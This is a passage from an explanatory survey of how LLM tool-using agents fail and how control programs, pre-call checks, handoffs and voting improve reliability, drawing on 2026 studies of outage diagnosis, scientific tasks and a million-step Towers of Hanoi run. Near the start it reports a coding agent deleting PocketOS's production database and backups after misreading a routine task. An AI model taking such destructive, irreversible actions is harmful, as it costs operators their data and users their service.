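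Few systems can automatically undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and that undoing a payment or a deletion was rarer still. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system, SagaLLM, that writes a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow and runs these actions in reverse order if something goes wrong.

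A tool call that runs successfully can still do harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and deleted its production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, which hosted the database, accepted the call through an older part of its interface. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that Railway also kept separate off-site backups in case of disasters.

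According to Tom's Hardware, Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and began applying its 48-hour deletion delay more broadly. PocketOS could not have recovered the data without the host's help, but with a delay, a deletion can be reversed for two days. The designer of a tool can therefore make an agent's mistakes less serious without changing the agent.

### Where checking the plan didn't help

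On τ³-bench, checking the plan brought no consistent benefit. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs with no invalid call, followed by the percentage that succeeded:

| Agent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 95 / 43 | 84 / 46 | 52 / 18 |
| Unenforced plan | 94 / 46 | 82 / 51 | 55 / 18 |
| Plan-conditioned ReAct | 93 / 51 | 79 / 49 | 60 / 18 |
| Checked plan | 93 / 46 | 81 / 45 | 51 / 14 |

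Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans become outdated in these tasks. BFCL mostly specifies the work in advance, whereas an airline or shop customer may reply with something the plan does not cover. They did not test this explanation. With GPT-5.4, there were also few invalid calls left for checking to prevent. That can't explain the Llama-4 results, because about half of those runs contained an invalid call and checking still did not help.

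Invalid calls were also not the main reason that runs with GPT-5.4 failed. Plain ReAct made no invalid calls in 155 of its 164 runs, but fewer than half of those 155 succeeded. A call can be valid and still be wrong, for instance when it refunds the wrong order.

In a follow-up experiment with GPT-5.4, each task's initial plan stayed the same while the check varied. When GPT-5.4 checked the plan, with up to five versions allowed, the TER rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The check added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task.

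In another condition, the program told the agent that its plan had passed a check, although nothing had checked it. Success was 7.3 points lower than with ordinary plan-conditioned ReAct (95% interval 1.2 to 14.0). Perhaps an agent told that its plan has passed is slower to change it when the customer says something new. This is only a guess, because success did not fall when GPT-5.4 actually checked the plans.

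### Which errors come first

First-error depth shows where a plan first goes wrong but not why. In *DisasterBench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) classified the first mistakes in plans for disaster response. They gave 14 models 233 tasks and descriptions of 26 tools, such as one that predicts flood depth and another that detects objects in fog. The models wrote complete plans, including the arguments for each call, but no tools ran. A program compared each plan with a reference plan and recorded the first difference.

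Across five planning methods, 8,523 plans failed. The first error was a wrong tool in 48.8% of them and a wrong parameter binding in 35.8%. A binding error means a step has the wrong inputs or outputs, or refers to the wrong earlier result. In the other 15.4%, the first error was structural, mostly unnecessary steps.

These shares depend partly on the scoring. At each step, the program checks the tool before the arguments, so a step with both errors counts as a wrong tool. A workable plan that differs from the reference also counts as a failure, whereas Rezaeian and colleagues' method would accept it. Many of the tools are also deliberately similar. For instance, one finds anomalies in images of forests and another in images of cities.

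The five methods were direct prompting, chain-of-thought, ReAct and two kinds of search. Tree of Thoughts generates several candidate plans and has the model vote on them. Reasoning via Planning (RAP) runs a longer search in which the model scores partial plans. The table converts the published figures into percentages of all plans, averaged over the models:

| Method | Correct plan | Wrong tool first | Wrong binding first | Structural error first |
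|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.1 | 8.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 51.4 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 6.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 46.9 | 27.8 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| RAP | 41.2 | 18.9 | 29.5 | 10.4 |
| ReAct | **54.3** | 26.6 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

Four of the methods chose a wrong tool first about equally often. ReAct's advantage over direct prompting came mostly from better bindings. Writing out each step apparently helps a model more with tracking inputs and outputs than with distinguishing between similar tools.

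However, the model writes the observations itself, as in the version of ReAct tested in *Select-Then-Decompose*, so it never checks a wrong assumption against a real result. The comparison is also uneven because the ReAct prompt contained four worked examples, the chain-of-thought prompt two and the direct prompt none.

Those examples may explain why small models gained so much. Ministral-14B got 20.2% of plans right with direct prompting, 33.5% with chain-of-thought and 50.6% with ReAct. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did best with Tree of Thoughts (73.4%) and slightly worse with ReAct (70.0%).

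Some parameter errors are caused by the output format. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 57.9% with direct prompting to 36.1% with chain-of-thought, and most of its failures became parameter errors. When the researchers turned on a setting that forces the output into valid JSON, a standard structured format, its score rose to 62.2%. Apparently the model's reasoning was sound, but writing it out at length interfered with the structured plan that followed. This result comes from a single run with one model.

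The most common error also depends on which tools the agent can choose from. *ToolWeaver* (2026) tested its trained model on ToolBench, a benchmark with thousands of real-world interfaces, and found that the first error was a wrong tool in 71% of failures in the simplest scenarios and 95% in the hardest. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) includes tests with only one tool and reports that most models consistently put wrong values in their arguments.

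Wrong values often come from misreading the user's request. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) found that models made far fewer errors when passing a value from one call to the next than when extracting one from natural language. In the refund task, copying `B` into `get_delivery` is easier than working out which order the customer means by "the cheaper of my last two".

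If a required value is missing, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it, according to a study summarized in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026). A schema doesn't prevent this and may even encourage it, because it requires the field to be filled. The developer can reduce the risk by giving the agent an explicit way to ask the user.

### Checking each call just before it runs

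A program can check each call against the current state of the environment instead of checking a whole plan in advance. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built such a check for coding agents in *StateMirror*. They first studied 4,398 runs of SWE-agent from a public 2024 collection, looking for calls that assumed something false about the environment, such as that a missing file existed.

They found 9,595 invalid calls among 120,801, or about 8%. At least one occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Failed runs were nearly twice as long on average, which gave the agent more chances to make a mistake, so this difference doesn't mean that invalid calls caused the failures. The share of calls that were invalid was only modestly higher in failed runs, at 8.2% compared with 6.2% in successful ones.

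Wrong assumptions about files and folders accounted for 43% of the invalid calls, and missing Python modules or names for 42%. Most of the rest broke a tool's rules, for example by giving its arguments in the wrong order. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to get a corrected command to run. In 30% of the traced cases, the agent never retried the command.

StateMirror intercepts a call before it runs and works in three steps:

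1. It parses the call, including any Python script the call would run, and lists the conditions that must hold.
2. It checks each condition in the live environment without changing anything.
3. If a condition is false, it tells the agent exactly which one. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.

In one example, the agent wrote a script that imported `DVC` from the `dvc` package. The package existed but contained nothing named `DVC`, so the check could report the error before the script ran.

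StateMirror caught 72% of the invalid calls among 2,508 labelled actions from four coding agents, and 94% of its warnings were correct. Most misses came from the parsing step, for instance when the parser did not recognize that a command-line option required a file. The best of three language models that judged the same actions caught 54% of the invalid calls, and 69% of its warnings were correct. That model took a median of about 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror.

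Shan and colleagues then ran SWE-agent with Qwen3.8 on 475 tasks and found 79 runs with an invalid call that StateMirror could block. They replayed each run up to that call, blocked it and let the agent continue. The agent's first replacement call fixed the reported problem in 73 of 78 cases. The replayed runs used 11.8% fewer tokens and took 15.8% less time than the originals. Because only a sixth of the runs were affected, the token saving across all 475 would be about 2% if the affected runs were of typical length.

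The number of solved tasks stayed at 48 out of 79. In a coding sandbox, an invalid call usually just produces an error message that the agent can read and act on, so blocking the call mainly saves time.

The same kind of check would be more useful for an agent that issues refunds. Before `refund` runs, a program could confirm that the order belongs to this customer, that the shop has not already refunded it, and that the order number came from an earlier lookup. Because the check runs just before the payment, it would account for anything that had changed since the agent wrote its plan.

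## How ReAct agents handle evidence in outage diagnosis and science

Checking each call before it runs can't help an agent that makes valid calls but misreads the results. In the refund task (pay back the cheaper order if it was late), suppose the agent lists the orders and then looks up order A, which came two days late. Both calls work, but the agent might then wrongly conclude that the shop owes a refund, without looking up order B.

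Two studies from 2026 examine this kind of failure in longer tasks. Agents looked for the causes of software outages in one study and did scientific work, such as identifying unknown molecules, in the other.

### Finding the cause of an outage

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested ReAct agents on ITBench, a benchmark of realistic incidents in Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a system that runs many small software services across a group of machines. When one service fails, the services that depend on it often fail too, so an alert may point to an affected service instead of the cause. In one scenario, the cause was a changed setting that made a traffic generator send far more requests, but the high error rate appeared in the service those requests overloaded.

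The agent works from a recording of the incident, which includes alerts, logs, performance measurements and recent configuration changes. It must name the components that caused the incident and explain how the fault spread. It can't test its answer by trying a repair, because a repair based on a wrong diagnosis could damage a live system.

The main comparison used 35 scenarios, each run three times. The ReAct agent ran on OpenAI's Codex software and had eight diagnostic tools, a command line and Python. A language model scored each answer against the known causes.

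### Where the agents lost the true cause

The researchers followed the true cause through each run and recorded where the agent lost it:

1. **Never seen:** the component never appeared in anything the agent read.
2. **Seen but not queried:** it appeared, but the agent did not request any data about it.
3. **Queried but not asserted:** the agent examined it but did not identify it as a cause.
4. **Asserted but left out:** the agent called it a cause during the run but omitted it from the final answer.

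Many failures occurred at the first stage. A chain of dependencies linked the true cause to the service with the alert, and the agent had a map of those dependencies but did not follow it far enough. Supporting evidence was also often missing from the context because the agent had never fetched it. It was much rarer for the agent to have the evidence and ignore it.

Jha and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is discovery, not reasoning. The distinction is less clear in a ReAct loop, because the model's reasoning determines what the agent looks up next. An agent that settles on a plausible cause too early will also stop looking for other evidence.

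The agent can also lose evidence it has already found. Incident data is too large for the context window, so the agent summarizes results as it goes, often before it can tell which details matter. A small configuration change may seem irrelevant until a later log entry shows which service it affected, and by then the agent may have left the change out of its summary.

The order of observations also matters. In one experiment, the researchers put paths from the symptoms to the true cause first, which improved the rate of correct majorities (explained below) by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. This order is itself a hint because choosing it requires knowing the answer, although the researchers describe it as adding no new information. The result shows how much a perfect search order could help, and a real agent could expect a smaller gain.

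### One correct run and a correct majority

Jha and colleagues measure consistency by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, with majority@k, the chance that more than half do. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then for three runs:

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

majority@3 = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.5, pass@3 is 87.5% and majority@3 is 50%. A large gap between the two therefore means that success varies a lot from run to run.

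The gap ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash to 32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash was the best model with ReAct. It diagnosed 89% of the scenarios correctly in at least one run and 74% in a majority of runs, but only 51% in every run.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was far less reliable, finding the true causes in 12.4% of runs on average (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*). If all scenarios were equally hard, that rate would give a pass@3 of about 33% and a majority@3 of about 4%. The measured values were 28.6% and 5.7%, so the model's successes were spread across the scenarios almost at random.

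Extra attempts help little here, because an operator with three different diagnoses cannot safely find out which is right. Voting helps only if most runs are correct, and for a model like GPT-OSS-120B it would give a worse result than a single run.

### Abandoned plans, repeated calls and bad checks

ReAct also leaves the model to manage the investigation, which the agents often did badly. Both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans more than half the time. Some plans became outdated and the agent did not revise them. Other times, the agent lost track of earlier steps as the context grew, or skipped the remaining steps because it had already settled on a cause.

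About 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls repeated earlier ones, much like the loops in the 2022 ReAct experiments. Most of these repeats were failed calls that the agent sent again without fixing them, rather than rechecks of data after new evidence appeared, which can be sensible. Many of the failed calls had simple syntax errors, such as malformed arguments or values of the wrong type.

Sebin and colleagues sorted the problems in 310 ITBench runs into 14 types. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 types of problem, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker models' mistakes tended to build on each other. For example, when a tool returned a minor error, Kimi K2 sometimes stopped investigating the incident and started debugging its own scripts. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of its runs, sometimes including the alerts it was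 supposed to explain.

Repetition was a poor predictor of failure, occurring in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones. The best predictor was a bad final check, in which the agent wrongly confirmed its own answer. This happened in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Part of that difference comes from the definition, because any check that accepts a wrong diagnosis counts as a bad one.

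Sebin and colleagues recommend that the program require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before a run can end. A cleared alert works as the test if the agent is allowed to repair the system. An agent that only diagnoses the fault cannot clear the alert, so its program would need a different test, such as whether the proposed cause explains every alert.

### A control program for the investigation

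In Jha and colleagues' alternative, Explanations over Graphs (EoG), a fixed control program rather than the model decides which component to examine next, fetches its data and keeps the records. The model examines one component at a time and labels it healthy, a symptom, an origin or undecided. It can also suggest other components to examine.

When a component's label changes, the program notifies the neighbouring components and has the model examine them again. The investigation ends when nothing is left to examine or the budget runs out. To prevent endless changes, the program marks a component as undecided if its label has flipped too many times. The final answer consists of the origins that no other origin explains.

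The paper illustrates this with a shop in which a frontend calls a gateway, the gateway calls a processor, and the processor calls a database. A flash sale increases traffic until the database runs out of memory, and users start to see errors. The investigation goes as follows:

1. The alert is on the gateway. Its records show failed calls to the processor, a connection missing from the dependency map. The model labels the gateway a symptom.
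2. The processor's calls to the database are timing out, so it is a symptom too.
3. The database has run out of memory. The model labels it the origin.
4. When the model examines the database again, the data shows that traffic from the processor is 30% above normal. The model changes the label to symptom.
5. That change leads back through the processor and the gateway to the frontend, where the logs show the flash sale. The model labels the frontend the origin.

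An investigation that stopped at step 3 would have blamed the database. Restarting it would have helped only until its memory filled up again.

The table shows the percentage of the true cause that the agents found in a majority of runs (majority@3 recall). The second column is for a ReAct agent whose prompt explained the EoG procedure, but no control program enforced it.

| Model | ReAct | ReAct with EoG instructions | EoG without label changes | Full EoG |
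|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | – | 74.3 | 88.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 |

Having a program direct the search produced most of the gain for three of the four models. Revising labels added between 6 and 14 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, which already searched well, the two contributed more equally.

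The abstract reports a sevenfold average gain in F1, a related score that also penalizes wrongly named causes. That figure averages four ratios, which range from 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 13.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. The average F1 score rose from about 29 to 85, or roughly threefold.

Explaining the procedure in the prompt made all three models less consistent than plain ReAct. This fits the earlier finding by Oota and colleagues that agents often depart from plans that nothing enforces. The zeros are surprising, though, because Gemini 3 Flash got 71.4% of the scenarios right at least once with these instructions. Even if its successes had been scattered at random, about nine of the 35 scenarios should have had two or more correct runs. Some other problem with the setup may have contributed.

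EoG also read more data than ReAct in most cases. GPT-5.1 used about 1.8 million input tokens per run with EoG and 0.8 million with ReAct, and GPT-OSS-120B used more than seven times as many with EoG as with ReAct. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent keep looking. But Gemini 3 Flash improved with EoG while using 37% fewer input tokens, so reading more can't be the whole explanation.

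The method needs a usable map of the system. It can add missing connections to the map, as in the flash-sale example, but it works only if the true cause is reachable from an alert, the relevant data exists, and the model labels components correctly.

### ReAct and native tool calls in science

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. Four areas mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, finding the ions in a solution, and working out a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, falls in between.

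In the ion task, for example, the agent can add reagents, heat the sample or do a flame test, and a simulation returns what a chemist would see. The sample is limited, so the agent has to choose tests that distinguish between the remaining candidates.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now well behind the best models. They ran each model both as a ReAct agent, which writes its thoughts and actions as text, and as an agent with native tool calling. The best combinations scored close to perfect on guided simulation tasks, but no combination reached 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and molecule tasks.

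To find out what predicted success, the researchers first tested each model's knowledge and reasoning in each area with separate questions. They estimated its ability, θ, using a standard statistical model of test results, in which the chance of a correct answer is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts any number into a probability.

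A second statistical model used these abilities to predict how often the agents would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance it explained, and the area and scope of the task accounted for 30.1%. The choice between ReAct and native tool calling accounted for only 1.5%.

### Ignored results and fixed beliefs

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in a sample of runs. They used only ReAct runs, because those contain written reasoning. The following patterns were common or notably rare:

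| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered a result and did not use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, the agent ignored evidence while trying to identify a molecule. It retrieved a list of 20 isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. The list included the correct molecule, but the agent guessed without consulting it.

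A molecular simulation went wrong because the agent mistook a directory for a file and never corrected that belief. When the simulation reported "lost atoms", the agent blamed the heating rate. It encountered three errors and stated six hypotheses during the run, but never revised a hypothesis.

These examples are clear failures, but the 68% figure is harder to interpret. Unused results were more common in the procedural tasks (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), even though agents did better on the procedural tasks. Many results in a routine procedure may need no response. An agent can also use a result without mentioning it, since written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced an action.

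This also helps explain why Jha and colleagues found so little ignored evidence. They tracked only the evidence for the true cause of an outage, while Ríos-García and colleagues looked for any result that the agent failed to take into account. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

The labels seem fairly reliable, since the model agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time on 25 runs. But recognizing a pattern is easier than showing that it caused a run to fail. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even the best reasoning models located the step responsible for a failure less than 15% of the time.

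### Giving the agent a head start

Ríos-García and colleagues then tested whether agents would do better if they started with part of an earlier run, successful or failed, in the context. The agent received either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The program also replayed the tool calls from those steps so that the environment matched the context.

In procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results, and steps from failed runs did little harm. In the molecule, ion and synthesis-planning tasks, the agent improved only when it received nearly all of a successful run.

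Consistency followed the same pattern. Without help, the agent's pass^k (the chance that all *k* runs succeed) fell below 5% on the ion and molecule tasks once *k* reached four to six. It fell about as fast when the agent received the first steps of a successful run. ReAct and native tool calling gave similar results.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' interpretation that better context can't repair the models' reasoning. The first steps of an investigation are often routine measurements that any agent would make, so repeating them gives little guidance. By the second-to-last step, most of the reasoning is done and the answer may already be in the context. The experiment did not test the help that might matter most, such as a mid-run prompt to compare a hypothesis with a result that contradicts it.

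### Whether the loop or the model is at fault

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures to the base model and argue that improving the surrounding software alone can't fix them. Their comparison can't settle this, because ReAct and native tool calling are both loops in which the model chooses each action, reads the result and decides when to stop. They differ only in how the model writes its actions. The 1.5% figure shows that this difference hardly matters, but it doesn't show that all control programs would perform alike.

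In the outage study, changing what controls the investigation had a large effect and also reduced how much the choice of model mattered. Majority recall with ReAct ranged from 5.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 74.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, a gap of almost 69 points, while the same four models were within six points of each other with EoG. Much of the difference between the models apparently came from how well they managed a search, a task that a program could do for them.

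Such a program is harder to write for open-ended science. For an outage, engineers have a list of components and a map of their connections, so software can make sure the agent examines each relevant component. There is no comparable map of hypotheses for an unknown molecule. A program could still require the agent to open a list it has retrieved, or reject a final answer that conflicts with a recorded measurement, but the model would have to propose the correct molecular structure itself.

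Neither study makes a good case for returning to a fixed upfront plan. In the flash-sale example, the map lacked the connection between the gateway and the processor, so a plan based on it would not have included the processor. The agent found the processor by tracing an error. EoG keeps this advantage because each result can add new components to the search. Even the plain ReAct agent with Gemini 3 Flash found the true cause at least once in 94% of the scenarios, so the loop could usually reach the evidence, though not every time.

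The same can happen in the refund task. The delivery record for order B might show that the parcel was lost and that the shop sent a replacement under a new order number. A plan written in advance would not contain that number, but a ReAct agent can look it up in its next step. To make sure it does, the control program could block any final answer until the agent has looked up every order number in the records for the customer's request.

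## How errors add up over long tasks, and a million-step test

An outage investigation or a chemistry task can take dozens of steps, and one early mistake can spoil every step after it. The simplest model assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that the agent can't repair a failed step. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

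Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For a success probability of *s*, the maximum length is about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step and 693 with 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore allow tasks ten times as long.

### Where the simple model fails

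None of the three assumptions holds well for agents. Steps differ in difficulty, and accuracy tends to fall as the context fills up, so *p* isn't constant.

Steps also aren't independent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in the material that later steps reuse, so the output can be consistent and still wrong.

The third assumption is too pessimistic, because agents repair some of their errors. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repaired half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent had already recovered from one error without help. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors in these runs, and from 76.0% of those of the same type as the first. The rate for all errors may be lower, since these agents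 had already shown they could recover.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that after a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recovered to solve the task, and in 72.6% the agent kept acting without correcting the mistake, according to model judges. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many faulty actions therefore seem to follow from an earlier reasoning error, which would remain if the agent fixed only the action.

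According to *The Horizon Gap*, asking a model to correct its own work without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve its reasoning and can make it worse. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing.

### Execution without planning

A long task can fail because the agent chose the wrong steps or because it carried out the right steps badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second cause by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it never had to choose a step.

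Answering without written reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy per turn was falling, either because the context was growing or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not count again.

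Both causes lowered accuracy. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer becomes a more likely continuation.

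Larger models solved only the first problem. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The program also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of those turns.

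Prompting models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Keeping only the most recent turns helped more, because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. A refund agent, however, might lose the order prices if its early turns were dropped.

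Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured the most words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 additions. These are 2025 models, so the figures don't show the current limit.

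Self-conditioning is harder to identify in real agents. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 48% of those on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA looked like self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct in such tasks is subjective, and an agent may also repeat a mistake for other reasons.

### Fresh contexts and the cost of a handoff

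Using a new model call for each part of a task avoids both a long context and a history of errors, but each call has only the information passed on from the previous one. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out when splitting a task this way is worthwhile.

They express the chance ε that a step fails as a loss, *g* = −ln(1 − ε), so that the losses of successive steps add up. Suppose the loss grows by λ for each token in the context. Each step adds *d* tokens, each summary is *u* tokens long, and the information lost in a handoff adds a loss of *h*. A fresh call for every step then beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

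2(*h* + λ*u*) / (λ*d*).

For long tasks, the best number of steps per call is about √(2*h* / (λ*d*)).

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, with 400 tokens per transaction and plausible values for the other parameters. A single agent fails on about 1% of transactions at the start and 19% by the hundredth. Handing off after every transaction becomes better than using a single agent at 22 transactions, but handing off after every four or five is best. According to the formulas, a single agent has almost no chance of completing 100 transactions without an error. The chance is about 5% with a handoff after each transaction and 16% with one after every five.

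Anchan and Sen then measured the losses on a real ledger task with one model. They predicted that splitting the task into calls of five steps each would beat a single agent from about 10 transactions onwards. The split version won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran no tests below 20 transactions, so they did not confirm where the advantage begins.

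### One million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to its limit by giving every step its own model call. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

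Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model wrote the next move and the resulting positions, which the program copied into the next prompt. The next call needed no other information about earlier steps.

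Even with a separate call for every move, a model that is 99% accurate on each move has effectively no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without a way to correct errors. The program therefore called the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other answer.

With two candidate answers and independent votes, the effect of *k* is easy to calculate. Suppose the correct answer wins after *j* + *k* correct votes and *j* wrong ones. This sequence has probability *p*^(*j*+*k*)(1 − *p*)^*j*. If every vote in it is reversed, the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*j*(1 − *p*)^(*j*+*k*). The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the chance that the vote picks the wrong answer is

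1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*).

For *p* = 0.99, this gives:

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance that a step fails | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Effectively 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Effectively 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring one more vote of lead makes failure about 99 times less likely, so the required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, where *p* is the chance that a vote is correct. For an accurate model, this is only slightly more than *k*.

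The method depends on small steps because votes count together only if they match exactly, and two long answers rarely match unless both are entirely correct. With 99% accuracy and a target of 95% success on the whole task, the paper's formulas imply that 100 moves per call would cost about twice as much as one, and 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as one.

### Suspect answers and one difficult step

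The researchers tested several models on samples of single moves. Small models without built-in reasoning made errors about as rarely as more advanced reasoning models, so they chose OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4.1 mini. A lead of three was enough for their target of 95% success. With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what they found for answers of normal length, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

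The program also discarded answers before counting votes if they were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including lists of positions in which a disk was missing or appeared twice. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model misread the rules early on, then went back and forth in its reasoning until it reached the length limit.

This filter helped mainly by making errors less likely to coincide. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. This happened far more often when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Rejecting both kinds of answer removed some of these shared errors but not all.

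The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 took 18. In the published samples of wrong answers for that step, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and concluded that disk 14 was on top instead of disk 2. It then moved disk 13 to that peg, which is illegal.

The wrong votes in those samples had the same move but different resulting positions, so they counted as different answers. If the positions had matched, the vote would have been closer. A short program that checked whether each move was legal would have rejected both.

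Voting had helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it with a Gemma3 model on the running-total task. The model produced each vote without written reasoning, and all the votes in a turn were based on the same history, which could contain mistakes. The Hanoi calls had neither problem, which may explain the difference.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to tool pipelines

The experiment shows that a modest model can be extremely reliable at a task already broken into simple steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy, and finding a good way to split a task is often the hard part, as the least-to-most experiments showed. In a preliminary test, they had the model split multiplication problems itself and vote on the splits. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This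 result is promising, but multiplication has a regular structure that most office work lacks.

The state of the puzzle was also fully known. The model could work out the result of a move without making it, whereas an agent has to call `get_delivery` to find out when an order arrived. Another customer's purchase or an employee's edit can change a shop's records between calls.

Votes in the experiment were only text, so they had no effect outside the model. The same holds for an agent that calls tools if it votes on a proposed call and the program runs only the winning one. If each vote is instead a complete attempt at the task, each can issue its own refund.

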